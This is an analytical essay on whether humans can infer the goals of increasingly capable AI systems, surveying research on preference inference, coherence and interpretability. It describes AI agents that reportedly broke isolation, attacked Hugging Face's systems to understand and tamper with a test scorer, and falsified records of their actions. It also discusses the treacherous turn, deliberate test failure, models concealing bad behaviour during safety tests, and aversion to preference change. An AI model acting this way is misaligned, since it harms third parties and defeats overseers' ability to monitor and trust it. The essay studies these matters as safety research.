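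A more worrying item in the catalogue concerns steps that are impossible in the agent's environment. The reward for such a step could be any number without affecting what the agent does. Someone who watched our ancestors eat fruit couldn't have learned whether they would like sucralose, because nobody could choose it yet. A successor's past behaviour likewise doesn't show how it would value options it hasn't had, and a mind far more capable than ours would keep finding new ones.

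An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that doesn't. In one of the models that Skalse and colleagues study, an agent that chooses between A and B takes A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more A is worth to it and β measures how carefully it chooses. If β is 1, the agent takes A 73 per cent of the time when *d* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when *d* is 3, so its lapses show how strong its preference is. A perfect chooser takes A every time, whether it prefers A slightly or enormously. To measure the strength of its preference, an observer would have to offer it gambles, such as a small chance of A against the certainty of B.

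This works only if the observer knows β. An agent with *d* = 2 and β = ½ cares twice as much as an agent with both at 1 but chooses half as carefully, so both take A 73 per cent of the time.

### The same choice with opposite motives

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

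Suppose an agent always takes A when it could have B. It may like A and choose what it likes, like B and choose what it likes least, or have no preference and take A by reflex. Its behavior would be the same in all three cases. People often do something like the second on a small scale, such as staying up until two in the morning when they want to sleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more watching can't help. Such an observer can predict everything the agent does without knowing what it wants, whereas Deep Blue's programmers knew it aimed to win but couldn't predict its moves.

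Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out silly ones, because some of them are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the agent's behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But adding very little to a description of the behaviour gives a complete explanation, such as that the agent acts by reflex and wants nothing, that it wants only to do exactly what it does and succeeds perfectly, or that it wants to do anything else and fails perfectly.

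Simplicity can't rule out the opposite of a sensible explanation either. Negating both the planner and the reward that correctly describe a person gives a description of someone who has the opposite goals but acts to defeat them, and so behaves in the same way. The program for this second description is hardly any longer than the first.

Simplicity could still favor the original explanation over the reversed one, but that depends on the programming language. In the usual version of this principle, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less likely. In a language whose basic instruction was to find the smallest number instead of the largest, the reversed explanation might have the advantage.

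Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than the silly ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. For example, it would have to include the effect found in one experiment, where people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers let those digits affect what they would pay for things. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to include that difference as well.

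### What a capability gap adds

People can work out each other's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. These assumptions play much the same role as the charity Davidson thinks we need to interpret a stranger. People don't share them completely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. But people agree well enough to understand everyday behaviour, such as a man waiting at a bus stop.

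We also have a fair idea of the mistakes humans make, but less idea of the mistakes a more capable agent would make. Suppose a superintelligence builds a dam and knocks it down a year later. It may have miscalculated. Or it may have wanted to see how the river would recover, or needed the dam for only a year for a reason no human would think of. If a human engineer had done this, we could usually say whether a mistake or a deliberate plan was more likely.

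Whether an agent's action was a mistake matters a great deal if the agent is going to improve. A machine that bends 5 per cent of its paperclips might want straight ones and be a little clumsy, or it might want one in twenty bent. Both explanations predict its present output equally well. But if it builds a cleverer successor with the same goal, the successor will make only straight paperclips under the first explanation and will keep bending one in twenty under the second.

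If a superintelligence pursues its goals almost perfectly, we know what its planner does, and most of what Armstrong and Mindermann found no longer applies. This is a good reason to think that some goals become easier to infer as intelligence increases. But a superintelligence may not be so reliable, since a mind could be far better than ours at nearly everything and still have odd weaknesses.

Even if the agent is perfectly competent, the observer still has to know what its actions lead to. Ng and Russell's test is whether another action would have led to something more valuable, and nobody can apply it without knowing what the other actions would have led to. Conitzer's ants knew nothing about the farms, so assuming that the humans were perfectly competent wouldn't have helped them. An agent also acts on its own beliefs, which may be false, or true but unknown to us.

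### Watching where the actions lead

An observer can see what a successor's actions achieve without following every step. If the successor dams one river, builds reactors beside another and covers a desert with solar panels, each project gives it more electricity. "It wants electricity" is the kind of short description Arbital suggests looking for, and it helps predict what the successor will do next. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a reward function is usually much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces.

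Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because someone could insist that the successor wants nothing and acts, by reflex, in whatever way produces the most electricity. But this person would expect exactly the same behavior as we do, so they have found the goal even if they don't call it one. The theorem is a serious obstacle to helping an agent get what it really wants, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to do for humans, but it is less of an obstacle to predicting what a competent agent will bring about.

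Observing an agent in varied situations can also separate goals that look alike at first. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier work which found that combining an agent's behaviour across several tasks reduces the ambiguity. In the best case, we can always find a new situation in which half the remaining goals would lead the agent to act differently from the other half. Twenty situations would then narrow a million possible goals to about one, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

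Observers can try to infer an agent's goal by listing candidates and ruling out those that don't fit its behaviour, but a goal that humans can't put into words wouldn't be on the list. The remaining candidate would then be whichever human idea fit best. Observers also can't set up a situation with options they have never thought of. And a clever agent may realise that somebody is testing it and behave accordingly, so twenty different tests may all be the same situation to the agent.

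### Good conduct as evidence of good goals

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, compares this last worry to an argument about God. Many philosophers think pointless suffering is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful creator. William Rowe's example is a deer that dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so Rowe concludes that it probably isn't. Sceptical theists reply that we can't draw this conclusion, because God may have reasons we can't understand.

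Danaher thinks Bostrom makes a similar argument about AI. Critics of Bostrom suggest keeping an AI in a controlled environment until it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replies that an AI with bad goals could behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. It could also fail some tests on purpose so that its developers underestimate it. So we can't conclude from its good behavior that its goals are good, just as we can't conclude from a deer's suffering that the suffering is pointless.

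Critics of sceptical theism say that its doubt spreads to everyday moral decisions. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a person who thinks that any suffering might serve some unknown good seems to have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has similar consequences, although they affect only what we believe about AI. If an AI could hide its abilities, one may already be doing so. He suggests, not very seriously, that a self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might be waiting to act.

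Danaher sees two ways to respond to this and doesn't choose between them. We could decide that the reasoning must be wrong, because it leads us to suspect Watson, and return to careful testing. Or we could accept the reasoning, in which case we should be even more frightened than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether.

Testing an AI can practically rule out bad goals that it hides carelessly, but not ones it hides perfectly. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have good goals, to have bad goals and hide them carelessly, or to have bad goals and hide them perfectly. If a careless AI has a one in ten chance of giving itself away in each test, its chance of passing a hundred tests is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An AI that passes them all is therefore almost certainly not the careless kind, and the probability that its goals are good rises from a third to about a half. More tests would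 barely change that probability, because an AI that hides bad goals perfectly would pass them too.

Bostrom's argument works even if we can understand the machine's reasons. We can see why a machine that wanted paperclips would pretend to be friendly, since con artists do much the same thing. So Danaher seems wrong to liken Bostrom's worry to David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume had no particular reason to expect the sun to stop rising, and the sun has no motive to deceive us. A system that knows when people are testing it, and that will have more power later, might have a reason to change its behaviour.

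The doubt therefore needn't extend to every machine. Suspicion is reasonable to the extent that a system could deceive us and would gain by it, and nobody had reason to think that Watson could plan such a deception. We also have evidence about AI systems that sceptical theists lack about God, because people built the systems and know something about how they trained them.

Someone who does appeal to reasons beyond our understanding has a harder time limiting the doubt. Danaher cites the philosopher Rob Lovering, who argues that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, because they all depend on some claim about what God would do. Similarly, if we can't infer anything from a successor's good conduct because its reasons may be beyond us, we can't infer much from its bad conduct either. A successor that flooded a city might be preventing something worse. We would also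 have to doubt Bostrom's prediction that most superintelligences would seek resources, since it is a claim about what they would do.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each had to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

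METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later came to a different conclusion after six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work.

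The order of events supports this. About two days before the attack began, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had got its answer and disqualify any that had cheated. They spent much of the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared them to students who had stolen an answer key and still weren't satisfied.

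In fact OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have handed in their answers for full marks. They wanted a good score and were acting sensibly on a false belief. But an observer who knew there was no check, and had seen only what the agents did, would probably have concluded that they were incompetent or that they wanted something other than a good score.

Wijk and colleagues knew about this belief because they could read more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning as they worked. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources that they could share.

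All of these are instrumental goals, and the agents' final goals are much less clear. An agent that wanted only a good score for itself would have good reason to cheat. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One of them had plenty of time left and worried about giving up its chance of succeeding, but agreed after the others urged it to, reasoning that its chance was probably close to zero. Another dropped a similar experiment because it might spoil its own result.

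These agents might have wanted to score well themselves, to help the group score well, or to do what other agents asked of them. Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help "peers", and report one researcher's observation that agents had been trained to cooperate in some cases. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training. Knowing this would help predict what the same agents would do with no test to pass.

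The investigators acknowledge that the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* are uncertain. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also couldn't question the model behind the other 95 per cent, because OpenAI had shut it down. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and several readers who commented on the forum copy thought that this and the narrow scope made it less than independent.

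Their conclusion about the scorer still seems likely to be right, because both the agents' actions and their written reasoning support it. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it, though Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. This makes the reasoning better evidence, since people are usually more candid in a diary they expect to keep private. A successor that expected humans to read its reasoning could tailor it to them, and the reasoning would then be no better evidence of its goals than its good behaviour is.

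## What measurements of increasingly capable AI systems show

The investigation of OpenAI's agents identified what one group of systems was pursuing on one occasion, so it couldn't show whether motives become harder to identify as systems become more capable. Testing that requires comparing weaker systems with stronger ones, or people with a system that already outperforms them. Researchers have done both, usually to answer other questions, and their results concern different senses of understanding.

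### Asking models to choose

An observer can identify an agent's goals only if the agent has fairly definite ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have such goals. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

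This gave them, for each pair, a probability that the model would choose *x* over *y*. They looked for a utility function that would explain these probabilities. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², because a model doesn't always answer in the same way, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a rabbit 0. If each has a variance of ½, the model chooses the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If each has a variance of 2, the probability falls to Φ(½), or 69 per cent.

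No utility function can fit a model that prefers a parrot to a rabbit, the rabbit to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle for a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. The largest models did so for less than 1 per cent of triples. As models became larger, the fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and a simple statistical method recovered the utilities more accurately from the network's internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

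More capable models' preferences seem to be easier to identify, and examining a model's choices can reveal preferences that it doesn't report. GPT-4o chose as though one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, but it may deny this preference when asked directly.

It is less clear whose preferences these are. The choices are hypothetical, so they have no consequences for the model. A model that imitated a consistent person well would also give consistent answers, and larger models imitate people better. The preferences might therefore belong only to the Assistant character that the network plays. The method also can't detect a goal that humans couldn't put into words, since humans wrote all 500 outcomes.

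Some of the preferences measured in AI systems seem to come from humans. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that a hyperbolic curve described GPT-4o's answers closely. On such a curve, a reward *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + *kn*) of its present value, for some number *k*. If *k* is 1, $1,500 in a month is worth only $750 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $77 and the $1,500 about $107, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the year has passed, it changes its mind and takes the $1,000. Humans tend to do this too, though a perfectly consistent planner would not. The hyperbolic curve fitted better as models became larger, in a comparison that leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Since reason doesn't require this pattern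 and it grows stronger with capability, it probably came from human writing.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had been reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. Goal-content integrity predicts this, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show present models resisting change. Models trained on the writing of Bostrom and Omohundro might also answer this way because they have learned what AIs are supposed to want.

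### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models go wrong. A model might fail in the same way every time, as an agent with a different goal would, or it might fail differently each time. They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 half the time and 15 the other half, as if it were aiming at the wrong number. Its average answer is 14, so its squared bias is 4², or 16, and its variance is 1. Variance therefore makes up 1/17 of its error, or about 6 per cent. Another model answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, as if it were aiming at the right number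 and missing. Its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure for exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were still much more incoherent than the others, although they were about as accurate.

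Model size had mixed effects on how random errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, they stayed as random as before or became more so, though this trend is noisy. In another experiment, networks of different sizes learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks became larger, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (random error), so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

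Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a successor's strangest actions will often have no motive behind them. This matters mainly for whether successors are predictable, since we can only estimate the odds of a random error.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20 per cent. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its incoherence is 50 per cent.

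Randomness is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. A model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has an incoherence of 90 per cent. If it averages nine answers, its variance falls to 1 and its incoherence to 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged o4-mini's answers. They caution that an agent in the world usually can't undo an action and try again. But it can often deliberate many times before it acts, and a superintelligence would have time to deliberate a great deal.

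They also chose tasks for which training was unlikely to reward anything but the right answer. They expect that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. In MacDiarmid's experiment, for example, the programming tasks rewarded cheating. The study's results therefore provide little reassurance about goals that training instils by mistake.

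### Whether the two studies conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they are sometimes less so. But the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured choices that models expressed with a single letter, and Hägele and colleagues measured only errors, many of them in long tasks. Similarly, a chess player may always say they would rather win than lose, and still blunder differently in each game. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first study is mostly about the reward and the second is mostly about the planner.

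The two trends have different implications for an agent that acts on its preferences for a long time. If the first trend continues, a successor's long projects will increasingly serve a steady set of goals. If the second continues, a growing share of the failures in those projects will serve no goal. Both could be true of the same agent. An observer would then have to separate the purposeful actions from the accidents, which is hard when the agent is cleverer than the observer.

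We can put many copies of an AI in the same situation, which we can't do with people, and this can help us tell a slip from a deliberate act. Suppose we tested thirty copies of a dam-building superintelligence this way. If only two knocked the dam down, we would suspect a slip. If nearly all did, we would look for a reason, though they might all have made the same mistake.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

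The opacity argument holds only if a successor has concepts that humans can't acquire. Chess allows a small test of this, because programs have long played better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

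Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it chose with its activity along ones it rejected. They treated a concept as a direction in this activity, built from as few components as possible, on which the chosen continuation scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. (For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the comparison.)

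Many of the directions the researchers found were useless or already familiar, so they tested whether a weaker player could learn from them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, on examples of each concept and checked its play on new examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because these weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

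Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. One grandmaster went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

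In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The queen is usually counted as nine points and the two pieces as six, but White gets a lasting advantage from the trade. The grandmaster called an idea in a related puzzle "not natural".

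The study included only four grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. All four were taught, so there was no untaught player to compare them with. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves. Still, the gains are large for players who had little left to learn from anyone else.

The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. They probably also learned something about its instrumental goals, since each concept concerns what is worth aiming for in a certain kind of position. But they already knew that its final goal was to win. If it had been playing for some other result, the same lesson might have taught them its concepts without revealing what that result was.

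The study is evidence against the claim that a weaker mind can never understand a stronger one's concepts. Unlike the child in Edward's example, the grandmasters could follow at least some of what AlphaZero had discovered. But the evidence is limited because Schut and colleagues threw out any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, so they couldn't have found one that was useful to AlphaZero and impossible to teach. Most people also couldn't have followed what the grandmasters learned. If successors' motives were similar, a few experts might understand them and everyone else would have to trust the experts.

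Schut and colleagues also admit that they find it hard to describe the concepts without oversimplifying. The grandmasters could apply some of them to new positions without being given a definition. By contrast, the person whose sister works on topology can name her goal but wouldn't recognise another example of it. The grandmasters' kind of understanding might be more useful for a successor's goal, even if people still couldn't state the goal.

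### Whether models come to represent the world alike

If all capable minds end up representing the world in much the same way, a successor is less likely to have concepts that no human could share. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

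Huh and colleagues based their evidence largely on comparing which items different models represent as similar. Given a thousand captioned photographs, for example, one can list the ten photographs that a picture model represents most similarly to a given photograph, then the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If six of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 0.6. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap was greater for more capable models.

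*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges this evidence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the larger pair will tend to have a higher best score by chance alone. Researchers can correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the items to remove any real correspondence, recalculating the score each time, and checking how far the original score exceeds the shuffled ones.

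*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but not the trend in measures that compare neighbours. More capable models are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they reply that the correction itself may have removed that trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best match over all layers.

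Researchers also disagree about what the convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what representations are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from the convergence, and suggests that some of the apparent agreement may reflect chance correlations.

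For the question of motives, it matters most whether models are converging with human brains as well as with each other, because two models could grow more alike while both became less like a brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a direct test. If larger and more competent models approach a true picture of the world, and brains have such a picture too, those models should resemble brains more closely. A positive result would be evidence against concepts opaque to humans, at least over the range of models tested.

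It would be much weaker evidence about goals. Two people can agree about which shops are near which and still want to go to different ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also had more similar utilities, but they suspect this is because the models had learned from much the same text. If they are right, the convergence gives no reason to expect a successor trained on different data to share the same preferences.

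### Reading what a model has not said

An observer might also look for a successor's motives directly inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say but hasn't said. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the last list determines the next word. If a middle layer's list *h* changes by a small amount Δ*h*, the final lists for the current word and later ones change by about *J* × Δ*h*, where *J* is a table of numbers that Gurnee and colleagues estimated by averaging over a thousand texts. Applying the model's usual last step to *J* × *h* gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring words describe what the middle layer contains.

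Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. They used a lens that translates activity in the model's layers into words. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" just before it answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby".

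The readable part of a model's activity is small but seems important. For a typical concept, it accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the pattern representing that concept. Swapping just this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, whereas swapping the rest did so 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic, where the research took place, says that Claude still conversed normally without the readable part but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

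The most direct evidence so far on whether motives can be identified from inside a model comes from Gurnee and colleagues. In a model that had learned to please a biased scoring system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model that had learned to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When a model was facing a safety test, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing the patterns behind these words could bring out bad behaviour that the model had been hiding. This partly answers Bostrom's worry about machines that behave well only when watched. If a model needs the part of its processing that the lens reads to plan a complicated deception, the lens should show words related to the plan.

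But a motive might guide a model without producing any words. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in which the next word had to be in the past tense. It chose the right tense every time, but "past" appeared on the lens only when they asked about the tense. Similarly, people crossing a road seldom think about wanting to stay alive, although that is why they look both ways. A successor might never need to put its final goal into words, even if that goal shaped everything it did.

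The lens also describes everything in the model's existing vocabulary, and the basic version uses only single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A concept with no human name could appear as the nearest word, as Ruth's new art appeared to Tom as "music", or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the structure approximately and incompletely. So although the lens is a good way to look for motives we already have words for, it is a poor way to find out whether others exist.

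Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it directly. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear companies will increasingly adopt designs that keep reasoning inside the network, until humans can't follow any of the steps. Observers would then lose some of their best evidence about the models' motives because of companies' design choices. That loss wouldn't show that the models had concepts beyond ours, since reasoning can become harder to follow without containing any new ideas.

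### How far the trends can be extended

Almost all of these systems learned from things that people wrote or photographed, so any familiar preferences and concepts they have may only reflect that training. Such similarities are reasonable evidence about the first successors, which will probably learn in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about a mind that learns mostly from its own experiments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to test for convergence in models that learn to predict the results of actions, as such a mind would be more likely to do.

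AlphaZero is a partial exception. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network, although it learned without human games and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a human. The game itself seems to have led humans and AlphaZero to some of the same ideas. But chess is a very narrow domain with fixed rules, and humans invented it. It is much harder to say whether studying physics or politics would lead a superintelligence to our ideas.

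The range of capability is also narrow. Neither study of coherence included a model released after 2025. Mazeika and colleagues plot most of their trends against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so a superintelligence might score about the same as a very well-read human. We therefore can't simply extend the trends to find out what a superintelligence's preferences would be like.

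A trend can also hold for a while and then fail. Most people can follow a recording played at one and a half times its normal speed, so someone who tested nothing faster might conclude that speed hardly affects understanding. At ten times the normal speed, nobody can make out a word. People who hold the opacity position expect a similar failure once the gap between humans and machines is large enough, but they don't say how large. Of the systems in these studies, only AlphaZero was clearly better than every human at its task, and world champions could still learn from it. This is a problem for the view that understanding fails as soon as machines overtake us, but not for Vinge's view, because he was comparing the gap to the one between humans and goldfish.
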